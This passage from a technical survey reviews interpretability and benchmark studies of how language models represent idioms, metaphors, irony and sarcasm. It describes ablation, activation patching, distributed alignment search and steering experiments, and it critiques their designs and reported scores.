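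Yao and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B write a follow-up question to each of 400 contexts from the Twitter data while they added the difference-of-means direction to its hidden states. The questions generally became more rhetorical as they added more of it. At the strongest setting, GPT-5.1 rated how rhetorical the questions were at around 7 out of 10 for several layers. The direction can therefore affect what the model writes, but this experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on it to understand a rhetorical question that someone else has asked. Testing that requires changing the hidden states while the model reads the question and checking whether its interpretation changes.

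## Changing hidden states to find which reading the model uses

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's hidden states that tests whether the model uses the information a probe can read from them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe worked well at one layer of BAGEL, a model that handles images and text, but changing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no selective effect.

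Idioms and metaphors suit this kind of test because the same words have both a literal and a figurative reading, and the model's next words show which one it is using.

### Ablation, patching and learned subspaces

*Ablation* removes information by replacing one component's output at certain tokens with zeros or with that component's average output over many inputs. The later layers then run as usual. If the model's answer changes, the component contributed to the original answer.

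Activation patching replaces information in a model's hidden states with different information. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs of the model on two prompts. Tuomi (2026) gives an example in *Contrastive Projection* using Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow".

1. Run the model on "The cold dog was" and save the hidden states.
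2. Run it on "The hot dog was" and record the probability of food words as the next word.
3. Run "The hot dog was" again, replace the hidden state of one token at one layer with the saved one, and see what changes.

| Token replaced | Layer | Continuation | Probability of food words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | too spicy for the child | 0.16 |
| "dog" | 2 | panting heavily | 0.00 |
| "dog" | 20 | too spicy for the little girl | 0.13 |
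| "was" | 2 | more expensive than the hamburger | 0.16 |
| "was" | 20 | shivering in the cold weather | 0.00 |

The word "dog" is the same in both prompts, so the patch transfers only what the model added to that word's hidden state from the word before. At layer 2, the food reading depends on the hidden state for "dog". By layer 20, attention has passed that information to "was", and changing the hidden state for "dog" has little effect. These results come from one pair of prompts and one measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results can vary with both.

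Replacing a whole hidden state transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. To transfer a single property, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search*, or DAS. They explain it with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network has two hidden numbers:

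*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The model outputs "true" if its two hidden numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, add up to more than 1.8. In the first run, the inputs (0, 1) give −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". In the second, the inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is "true". If *h*₁ represented the first input, copying it from the second run into the first should change the output to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the output stays "false", because each hidden number mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of numbers by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so that one coordinate equals the first input. Copying that coordinate from the second run into the first and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which changes the output to "true".

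In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses a token, a layer and a number of directions, *k*. She patches many pairs of inputs along those directions only:

*h*_patched = *h*_base + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)

The columns of *R* are the *k* directions. Training adjusts them, leaving the model unchanged, until the patch produces the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of new pairs on which the patch produces the predicted answer.

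Even a subspace with a perfect score may not encode the relation it seems to encode. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They found a subspace that scored 100% and seemed to encode whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could then split this subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words themselves, so it encoded the wording rather than an inferred relation. Likewise, a subspace that seems to encode "she means she left no prints" could contain little more than "gloves" and "fingerprints".

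The training can also exaggerate how much a subspace matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole hidden state does. In one example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, it moved the answer three times as far. The effects of the separate parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so if one direction moves the answer by 3 and the whole state moves it by 1, the rest of the state must move it back by about 2. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, which favours directions that the rest of the hidden state normally counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes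 a related illusion, in which patching a subspace activates a normally dormant pathway.

### Two readings of "kick the bucket"

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed intervention study of figurative language. It uses 245 English idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible, and puts each into a sentence that breaks off before a word that would show which meaning is intended, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A model using the figurative meaning, "die", should continue with a word like "old" or "sick", while one using the literal meaning should prefer "angry" or "mad".

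To find words that show which reading a model uses, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a figurative and a literal paraphrase of each idiom. For "kick the bucket", these were "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". The 20 next words that Llama favoured most strongly after the figurative paraphrase, compared with the literal one, became the figurative set. The 20 it favoured most strongly after the literal paraphrase, compared with the figurative one, became the literal set. A model's figurative score is the total probability it gives to the figurative set, and its literal score is the total for the literal set.

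In the main experiments, which used Llama 3.2 1B, Oh and colleagues ablated one part of one layer at a time by replacing its output at the idiom's tokens with the average over all the idiom sentences. Ablating attention had the largest effect at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), where it lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Ablating the early feed-forward steps, which process each position separately, had a similar effect. This part of the model therefore both retrieves the figurative reading and suppresses the literal one. Ablation changed little from layer 4 onwards.

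Oh and colleagues repeated the ablations on the paraphrases to check whether the early layers are important for sentences in general. Ablating the feed-forward step at layer 0 also disrupted the paraphrases, but ablating it at layer 1 affected them significantly less than the idioms.

They also did the reverse, patching the outputs of the early feed-forward steps and of 20 attention heads from the idiom sentence into "He would kick the container because he was so". (Attention heads are units within a layer that each gather information from other positions independently.) The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, while patching random components changed either score by less than 0.01. The results varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58, so the patch probably did not shift the scores this way for many idioms.

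### Separate paths for the two readings

The model keeps the literal reading after it retrieves the figurative one. Oh and colleagues traced how each reading reaches the final token of the sentence. One route runs through "because", the word after the idiom, and the other runs directly from the idiom. To test the route through "because", they replaced that word's hidden state with the one from a paraphrase. To test the direct route, they replaced the idiom's hidden states and restored the original state at "because". The table gives the largest change at any layer.

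| Route tested | Paraphrase patched in | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | "die" | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | "kick the container" | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | "die" | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | "kick the container" | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the route through "because" mainly carries the figurative reading and the direct route mainly the literal one. The evidence for the direct route is good, since overwriting its literal content lowered the literal score by 0.25, while overwriting its figurative content lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. For the route through "because", the corresponding drops were almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.10. Better evidence that this route favours the figurative reading is that, after layer 4, the hidden states at "because" are closer to the meaning of "die" than to that of "kick the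 container". The other three models they tested, from the Llama and Qwen families, showed the same general division.

### How context shifts the balance

Oh and colleagues then put a sentence before the idiom. "His breath rattled after every step" favours the figurative reading, and "The vending machine ate his coins" favours the literal one. After a figurative context, ablating the early feed-forward steps lowered the figurative score by up to 0.62 and raised the literal score by up to 0.66. After a literal context, the same ablation still lowered the figurative score by up to 0.33. The model therefore retrieved some of the meaning "die" even after a literal context, though less than after a figurative one.

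When an idiom followed a literal context, ablating attention in layers 3 to 7 raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one, so these layers normally bring in the context and strengthen the literal reading. Oh and colleagues also made the idiom's tokens attend to the opposite context. This shifted the interpretation towards that context, mostly when they made the change in layers 2 to 6.

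The experiment included only idioms for which the context had moved the model's scores in the right direction, so it shows how the model uses context when it succeeds, but not what goes wrong when the model ignores the context.

### A circuit for eight idioms

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) studied a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and traced individual connections between tokens. He compared the hidden state at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with the one at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, their similarity was about 0.6, while the similarity for variants such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. Gomes then replaced the connections one at a time with their values from a variant, and kept those whose replacement changed the similarity by more than a small threshold. These connections form a *circuit*, a part of the network that is enough to produce the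 effect.

He did this for eight common idioms. In general, attention combined the idiom's words in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this processing happened at the idiom's last word, which makes sense because "a piece of" may not end in "cake". One attention head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms, and several other heads also mattered for more than one.

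The two studies used different models and methods, but both found that most of the retrieval happens in early layers and that some heads are used for many idioms. They differ in what they can show about the literal reading. Gomes measured only how close the hidden state came to a figurative paraphrase in the first few layers, so his results don't show whether a literal route competes with the figurative one, or which reading reaches the output.

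Gomes also checked whether the shared head responds to a general mark of idiomaticity. A head's attention depends on a match score between pairs of tokens. The score was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked" but 10 for "bucket" and "missed". It was 70 for "boat" and "missed" but 18 for "boat" and "kicked". The head therefore matches the particular words of each idiom, which resembles a separate lookup for each one.

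### A shared subspace for metaphor

Li and colleagues did find something general for metaphor. They patched between "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", using prompts that gave four labelled examples and ended in "This sentence is:", to be completed with "literal" or "metaphoric". Patching at the full stop strongly influenced the answer. So did patching at the word that differed and at the final colon, but these were bound to matter, since the word distinguishes the two sentences and the model produces its answer at the colon. The full stop is identical in both prompts, so its influence must come from information the model has gathered there about the sentence.

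They trained DAS on the full stop's hidden state in seven models, using 16 or 32 directions. The training examples used adjective phrases from eight domains, such as temperature, taste and texture. The table shows the resulting scores and how well the same information steered generated text.

| Model | DAS score | Literal to metaphorical, mean difference / DAS | Metaphorical to literal, mean difference / DAS |
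|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 33% / 12% | 25% / 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 44% / 34% | 3% / 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 34% / 28% | 15% / 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 52% / 19% | 28% / 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.69 | 38% / 16% | 24% / 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 26% / 47% | 21% / 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 29% / 15% | 8% / 19% |

The DAS scores range from 0.64 to 0.84 and are about 0.8 or higher in four models. Li and colleagues trained DAS to increase the gap between the two answers without limit, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this kind of objective inflates effects. The scores need a baseline, which could be obtained by copying the full stop's whole hidden state on the same sentences.

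A subspace trained on all eight domains worked better than subspaces trained on one domain each, which Li and colleagues take as evidence for a general concept of metaphor. The general subspace also had more training examples. When they removed that advantage in Gemma 2 9B, it still did better in six domains but worse in the other two, light and temperature.

In the steering test, the models had to explain an adjective by completing a prompt such as "The pavement was icy. The meaning of 'icy' is:". Li and colleagues steered them by either adding the mean difference between metaphorical and literal hidden states or using the DAS subspace. At normal strength, steering changed few explanations. The percentages in the table are for five times that strength, at which Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" as "extremely cold and unfriendly" instead of "extremely cold and slippery". Later experiments use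 similar methods to steer models towards irony or change how they read a user's intent.

Steering towards metaphor succeeded in 12% to 52% of cases, and steering towards literal meaning in only 3% to 28%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to imagine a figurative sense for "warm coffee" than a literal one for "warm welcome". A high DAS score did not guarantee good steering. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest score, but its subspace made only 15% of literal explanations metaphorical. Qwen 2.5 72B also judged all the explanations, including its own, and agreed with one of the researchers on 79% of 100 explanations from Gemma 2 9B. It could also count odd explanations as successes, such as one describing a pavement as unfriendly, which is figurative but hardly a sensible reading of the sentence.

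### One direction per word

Tuomi reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He tested four adjectives in Phi-2 ("cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy") with pairs of prompts like these:

- "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was"
- "The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was"

He subtracted one prompt's final hidden state from the other's and found which words the difference made more probable. For "cold", the metaphorical side gave words such as "tense" and "mood". For "sharp" it gave "tone" and "sarcastic", and for "bright" it gave "gifted" and "grades". The directions for "cold" and "heavy", which both describe moods here, had a similarity of 0.58. The direction for "bright" was almost unrelated to the others, with similarities of 0.03 to 0.14.

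Tuomi then added one word's direction to another word's context. If the model had a single axis from figurative to literal, the literal direction for "cold" should shift "sharp" from its meaning in "a sharp tone" to its meaning in "a sharp blade". But at three times its natural strength, the direction made Phi-2 continue "The tone was" with "below zero". Tuomi concludes that, for these four words, the model has no single feature for figurative language and instead maps each word to its own target domain, such as emotion or intelligence.

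The design makes that result more likely than it should be. One prompt ends in "The temperature was" and the other in "The atmosphere was", so the difference between them would contain temperature and mood even if neither prompt mentioned anything cold. Running the same endings without the sentences before them would show how much of each direction comes from the metaphor.

The two studies mostly measure different things. Li and colleagues prompt the model to label whether a sentence is metaphorical, and after four solved examples it may well have computed its answer by the full stop. The subspace may then hold a general label for the task, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be adapted to classification. Tuomi's prompts require the model to predict what comes next, which depends on the content of the particular metaphor, because a label marking "cold" as figurative would not be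 enough to produce "tense". A model could use a separate mapping for each word and still compute a common label when prompted for one.

They do differ on generated text. Steering with a single general subspace made some explanations metaphorical, which would be unexpected if the four mappings were unrelated. But many metaphorical adjectives describe feelings or character, so steering may partly push the model towards such words. That would explain "unfriendly" pavement, but not "clear broth", which Qwen or another tested model explained as "transparent and easy to understand" when steered. Training the subspace on seven domains and testing it on the eighth would help to show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues tested the general subspace only on domains it had been trained on, though with different examples.

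### Metaphor and the pattern of changes across layers

In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) asked how metaphor affects the model's computation as a whole. They compared the same word in a literal and a metaphorical sentence, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". At each layer, they recorded the position of the word's hidden state along one direction, the average difference between metaphorical and literal updates. These positions form a curve across the layers.

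Some features of such a curve span a single layer and others span many. At each depth, a wavelet transform, a standard tool for separating short features of a signal from long ones, gives the share *p*ⱼ of the curve's energy at each span *j*. *Conditional scale entropy* measures how evenly the energy is spread:

*H* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

It is zero if all the energy lies at one span and highest if every span has an equal share. Doubling every update leaves it unchanged, so it depends on how the updates are distributed across spans, not on their overall size.

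In all five models, from GPT-2 Small to the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, the entropy was higher for metaphorical words in a stretch of early to middle layers. Literal sentences of differing complexity did not show this effect. In another control, "She is a lightning bolt" and "She is a speeding bullet" both differed from "She is very fast", but not from each other.

The differences are tiny, though. In GPT-2 Medium the entropy lies between 2.2 and 3.1, and metaphor raised it by an average of 0.017 in the layers concerned. The measure also depends on the chosen direction, which Chakrabarti and colleagues derived from the same 25 sentence pairs they tested. When they applied it to 200 pairs from ordinary texts, the effect appeared in layers 0 to 4. When they derived a new direction from those texts, with a similarity of 0.964 to the old one, the effect moved to layers 5 to 10, within the range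 they had found before. They read this as confirmation, but it is also a reason for caution, because a small change of direction moved the effect by several layers.

In a check by Chakrabarti and colleagues, the direction from the 25 vivid pairs put the metaphorical word on the expected side in only 107 of the 200 ordinary pairs, close to chance. Perhaps worn-out metaphors barely register as metaphors, or perhaps metaphor has no single direction and different metaphors need different ones. The researchers did not intervene on the models, so their results show that metaphor goes along with a different pattern of computation, but not whether the model needs that pattern to understand the sentence.

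### Stored meanings and inferred ones

A model can know that "kick the bucket" means "die" the same way it knows what "perish" means. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested this by giving models idioms without context and asking for the figurative meaning. Proprietary models did consistently well, even in languages with little training text. Gomes's circuit matches each idiom separately, which also looks more like retrieval than reasoning. Many of the metaphors are just as conventional. Dictionaries list "unfriendly" as a sense of "cold", for example.

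These interventions are therefore good evidence that a model can hold two readings of the same words, and that context helps determine which one affects its next words. They are much weaker evidence that a model infers what a speaker means. A model can choose between "die" and "kick a pail" without considering what the speaker knows or wants. But when the woman says "I wore gloves" to imply that she left no prints, she uses every word in its ordinary sense, so the model can't get the implication from a stored second meaning of "gloves".

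Testing that kind of inference requires patching something the prompt never states. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers take a hidden state from a prompt that states a practical constraint and patch it into a prompt that only implies the constraint. They also patch it into a matched prompt with the constraint removed. The patch succeeds only if it clearly changes the model's decision where the constraint applies and leaves the decision nearly unchanged where it doesn't.

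## Testing irony and sarcasm

Irony is a sharp test because the speaker's evaluation can reverse while the wording stays the same. When a woman watches her cake collapse and says "That went well", she means that it went badly. A dictionary can explain "kick the bucket", but it doesn't list "badly" as a meaning of "well", so a model has to use the clash between her words and what she has just seen. If the cake had risen, the same remark would be sincere, so a classifier that sees only the remark must get one of the two versions wrong.

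*(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model taking an ironic remark literally. A teacher tells the principal "This one is really sharp" about a new student who did poorly on her entrance examination. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a probability of 0.99 to the option that the student is smart and 0.002 to the option that she is not very clever.

The basic rational speech act model makes the same mistake. Its literal listener gives zero probability to any state in which the words are false, and the layers above never restore it. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the model can only conclude that the weather is amazing. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues repair this by adding the speaker's strategy *r*, such as speaking literally or ironically, in a context *c*:

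L₁(*m* | *c*, *u*) = Σᵣ L₁(*m* | *c*, *u*, *r*) · P(*r* | *c*, *u*)

Suppose a speaker calls the weather "amazing" during a blizzard, and the listener thinks it 90% likely that the remark is ironic. The listener then assigns a probability of only about 10% to the speaker meaning "amazing", and most of the rest to "terrible". This requires the listener to notice that the remark may be ironic and to work out what the speaker means by it, two abilities that tests often don't separate.

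### Whose irony counts

Sarcasm is usually verbal irony that mocks or criticises someone. Saying "Lovely weather" in the rain is ironic, while saying "Nice parking" to a driver who has blocked the gate is sarcastic. Researchers often treat the two as the same. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) also includes situational irony, in which events turn out contrary to expectation. Situational irony doesn't need a speaker, so a model's ability to recognise it isn't evidence about whether the model represents what speakers imply.

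Datasets also differ in who decides what is ironic. In iSarcasm, the people who wrote the tweets supplied the sarcastic examples. For the SemEval-2018 competition dataset, researchers collected tweets with irony-related hashtags and had linguistics students label them. The writer's label is the better target because implied meaning depends on what the speaker intends, but a writer can intend irony that no reader could find. One post officially labeled "ironic" reads "Would they take it back?", and a human evaluator was unsure whether it was ironic.

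Scores depend heavily on which datasets are used for training and testing. BERT scored 0.69 on iSarcasm and 0.78 on SemEval when Yi and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, but only 0.45 to 0.51 when they trained it on one and tested it on the other. Both datasets consist of tweets, so the platform can't explain the drop. Differences in the labels may explain it, although the proportion of ironic tweets also differs (14% in iSarcasm and half in SemEval).

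A correct label doesn't show that a model represents what the author meant. One woman tweeted, "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen." She explained that she meant "I know you're busy but can I have a cuppa please?" GPT-3.5 reworded the tweet as "My husband seems to have trouble locating the kitchen."

### Detection scores and what wording explains

Yakura's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* (2024) found that larger models were better at understanding metaphors but not sarcasm. Newer models have largely overcome this, at least on clear cases. In Haman's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 posts about academic research in five categories, including praise and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of the labels. Llama 3.2 3B matched only 4% on the hard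 sarcastic posts. Guessing among five categories would match 20%, so the model was consistently putting sarcasm in some other category, probably praise.

Haman kept only posts on which three leading models all agreed, which removes the doubtful cases. Scores on posts written by people are much lower. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on two collections of forum posts and on the SemEval tweets. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) used political comments from Reddit, where a comment counts as sarcastic if its author added "/s".

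| Dataset | Accuracy without training on the dataset | Accuracy after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, IAC-V1 | GPT-4.1-mini 72.5% | BERT 65.5% |
| Forum posts, IAC-V2 | GPT-4.1-mini 76.8% | BERT 79.1% |
| SemEval tweets | GPT-4.1-mini 69.9% | BERT 70.7% |
| Reddit comments | GPT-4 70% | Llama 2 13B 83.5% |

People averaged 83% on the Reddit comments. An earlier classifier that looked only at pairs of adjacent words scored 77%, better than GPT-4. Half of the comments are sarcastic, so guessing would score 50%, and the classifier achieved 27 of the 33 points by which people beat guessing. A model trained on such comments could therefore reach 83% with little inference about what anyone meant. The scores don't prove that GPT-4 understands less than the classifier, because the classifier had thousands of examples from the same forum and GPT-4 had none.

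A sarcasm test has to delete hashtags and marks such as "/s", or a model can just look for them. But authors often add the mark because their words alone would not reveal the sarcasm, so deleting it can leave an item that nobody could answer.

The evidence on exaggeration is mixed. With Yi and colleagues' prompting method, Gemini 1.5 scored 0.85 on exaggerated posts and 0.74 on general ones from the same forum, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.76 and 0.74 respectively. The exaggerated posts were also longer, which gave the models more information.

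### Finding irony where there is none

In the Reddit test, Llama 2 13B's chat version scored almost the same as a model that calls every comment sarcastic. Its accuracy was 0.51 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the sarcastic class, was 0.67, compared with 0.50 and 0.67 for calling every comment sarcastic. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.75. With equal numbers of sarcastic and other comments, these scores imply that GPT-4 caught about 90% of the sarcastic comments but also called about half of the others sarcastic.

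GPT-3.5 mislabeled non-ironic text as ironic even more often on iSarcasm. When Yi and colleagues simply asked whether each tweet included irony, the model labeled roughly 70% of the non-ironic tweets ironic, if the published scores are averages over the two classes, as they appear to be.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares models with people on ironic remarks and non-ironic controls. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people on the irony test. GPT-3.5 scored lower, but all its mistakes were on ironic remarks. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both ironic remarks and controls, so it was poor at telling them apart. All three models are now old, but scoring the two kinds of remark separately is still the right design, because a single score would have hidden the difference between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B.

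GPT-3.5 therefore detected irony too often in tweets and too rarely here. The tweets came without their conversations, and asking whether a short text "includes irony" may suggest that it does. Surface cues can also lead models to detect too much irony. *Irony in Emojis* (2025) reports that GPT-4o generally rated emojis as more likely to signal irony than people did.

### Whether step-by-step prompts help

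Asking models to reason in steps has mainly helped weaker ones, and part of the gain may come from the models calling more texts ironic. Inoshita and Mizuno tried three prompting methods that work through contradictions or other cues on GPT-4.1-mini, and its average accuracy fell from 73.1% to between 70.2% and 72.2%. For GPT-3.5, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the average score over Yi and colleagues' six datasets from 0.45 to 0.58, but adding six worked examples as well lowered it to 0.31. On iSarcasm, by the same calculation as before, the step-by-step prompt alone cut the share of non-ironic tweets that GPT-3.5 called ironic to about a third, and adding the examples raised it to over 90%.

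*Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) reports the largest gains, in tests on 150 sarcastic texts in each of three varieties of English. Its five-step prompt has the model identify the situation, separate real beliefs from pretended ones, propose an explanation of the sarcasm, check that explanation against the context and revise it. The table gives the share of texts each model recognised as sarcastic.

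| Model and prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, plain | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, five steps | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, five steps | 90% | 92% | 79% |

Every text was sarcastic, so a tendency to find sarcasm where there is none could not lower the score. The third step also requires an explanation of the sarcasm before the model has classified the text as sarcastic or not. Without sincere texts in each variety, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from better understanding.

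The lower scores for Indian English may also partly reflect a lack of context. The model could answer that it needed more context, and this answer accounted for 43 of Gemma's 61 errors with the plain prompt. When Singh and colleagues let it search the web, those errors fell to 4, while it still called 18 texts not sarcastic. Gemma may have lacked local knowledge more than the ability to recognize sarcasm. The Indian texts were also shorter, averaging 14 words against 48 for the Australian ones.

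Results from Sato and colleagues are another reason to suspect over-reading. In three of their models, step-by-step reasoning raised irony scores from 55% to 66%, 47% to 51% and 40% to 44%, and a summary of Grice's theory raised them further, to 73%, 70% and 55%. But on polite deceit, the same summary lowered scores compared with the plain prompt, from 78% to 76%, 77% to 66% and 82% to 72%. Polite lies and ironic compliments both praise something bad, but only the liar wants the hearer to believe the praise. The models may have started to mistake lies for irony, though the scores don't show which wrong answers they chose.

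### The same positive word in two situations

Researchers can test how a model handles irony by examining its hidden states, without asking the model about it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emo-H2A* while building a robot whose face changes with each word a language model produces. They needed a running measure of *valence*, or how positive or negative the content is.

They did not train a probe. A model computes its next-word probabilities by comparing its final hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token. Liu, Huang and colleagues averaged the lists for 50 very positive words (*e*₊) and for 50 very negative ones (*e*₋), and took the direction between them:

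*v* = (*e*₊ − *e*₋) / ‖*e*₊ − *e*₋‖

The valence of a hidden state *h* is *v* · *h* / ‖*h*‖, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. By construction, it is high when the model favours positive next words and low when it favours negative ones.

They then made 200 triplets from iSarcasm material. Each item has a sentence describing a situation, followed by a quoted remark. With the cake, a triplet would look like this:

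- Sarcastic: the cake collapsed, and she said "That went well."
- Sincere: the cake rose perfectly, and she said "That went well."
- Literal-negative: the cake collapsed, and she said "That went badly."

Across 194 triplets, the valence in Qwen2.5-0.5B was on average 0.22 lower in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one at the main positive word, such as "well", and 0.19 lower at the end of the item. In Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 0.16 and 0.20. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that the measure responds to the situation and not just to the word, and the experiment supports this conclusion well.

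This result does not show that either model recognised sarcasm. The two versions differ both in what the speaker means and in how bad the situation is. A sentence about a collapsed cake makes negative words more likely to follow, whatever anyone says about the cake, and the measure tracks that likelihood. The first sentence alone could therefore explain the drop. Studies of people have the same problem. In *What's behind a P600?*, which recorded brain responses to irony, an opera singer says "Tonight, we gave a superb performance" after either a terrible performance or an impressive one.

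### Separating irony from spillover

The literal-negative version describes the same bad situation as the sarcastic version, so comparing them tests whether positive wording still raises the valence when things have gone badly. It mostly didn't. At the end of the item, the two versions were within 0.15 of each other in 81.5% of triplets. This result is consistent with the model taking "That went well" to mean that it went badly, but also with the situation setting the valence and the remark having little effect.

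A fourth version, in which the cake rises and she says "That went badly", would help a little. If "well" and "badly" produced very different readings after a success but nearly the same reading after a failure, the remark would generally affect the reading and lose its literal effect only where irony is likely. Even then, the readings after a failure might be close together only because they were already too low to fall much further.

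A better comparison keeps the bad outcome and the positive words, and changes only what the speaker knows or intends. Research on children already uses such stories. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* describes one in which Simon, unaware that his grandmother has seen his messy room, falsely says that he did a really good job of cleaning it and wants her to believe him. Such stories help to show whether children understand irony or just pick the opposite of whatever someone says. The cake story could have the following versions, each ending in "That went well."

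| Situation | What she is doing | Valence of "well" under spillover | Valence of "well" if it tracks her meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cake collapsed while she watched | Being ironic | Low | Low |
| The cake collapsed after she left, and she doesn't know | Sincere but mistaken | Low | High |
| The cake collapsed, and she is hiding it from her guest | Lying | Low | High |
| The cake rose | Sincere | High | High |

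The three bad situations would need equally negative wording. The researcher should also read the valence at "That", before the positive word. If the valence is already 0.22 lower there, the situation alone explains the drop. She could run this check on the existing 200 triplets.

### Steering towards irony in six languages

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested whether a steering direction from one language works in another. They tested four models in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Each direction was the average difference between the hidden states for figurative examples and those for plain image captions. The models then continued other captions with no instruction about style, and DeepSeek-v4-flash judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

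| Figure of speech | Comparisons | Without steering | Direction from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| All | 408 | 12.1% | 20.4% |

Some of the effect transfers, mostly for metaphor. The rate of irony tripled but started very low, and the rate of sarcasm barely changed. The languages also seem to share part of the direction. The average of the other languages' directions worked at least as well as a language's own direction in 15 of 24 model-language combinations. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues removed the shared part from a language's own direction, steering became weaker in all 24.

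The languages may share something broader than irony. In a smaller test on English and Chinese, directions for the intended figure of speech raised its rate by 9.2 points, but directions for the other figures raised it by 6.7. The English irony examples were tweets and the literal examples were image captions, which differ in more than irony, and Liu, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the directions can reflect genre, register and wording. When they replaced the captions with non-ironic or non-sarcastic examples from figurative-language datasets, steering Qwen3-8B across languages raised irony only from 1.0% to 3.9%, and sarcasm fell from 0.5% to zero. With captions as the literal examples, the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that were mostly or wholly incoherent also rose with steering, from 1.5% to 20.9%.

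Even if steering cleanly made a model write ironically, that would be weaker evidence than the model understanding irony correctly. After being steered with a Chinese irony direction, Ministral continued a caption about a woman on the phone with a complaint containing "*Great*", "how much I *love* this" and scare quotes around "urgent". A model can learn that style from the many texts that use it. When writing, it can also choose a situation that suits the joke, and it doesn't have to infer what another speaker knows or believes. A reader of "That went well" gets no such markers and has to work out the speaker's attitude from the situation.

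One way to test understanding would be to remove a direction that carries irony while the model reads the cake stories. If the model uses that direction to understand irony, it should then answer that the woman who watched her cake collapse is pleased with it. Its answers about the woman who is lying and the one who doesn't know should stay the same.

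## When a model represents what a user wants but does not act on it

In most of the tests so far, the speaker was a character in a story or dialogue. When someone uses an assistant, the speaker is the user, and she often implies what kind of reply she wants. Her *communicative intent* is what she is trying to achieve by sending the message. A model could represent this intent correctly and still send the wrong kind of reply, just as it could represent "she means she left no prints" and still put the fingerprint test at the top of the detective's list.

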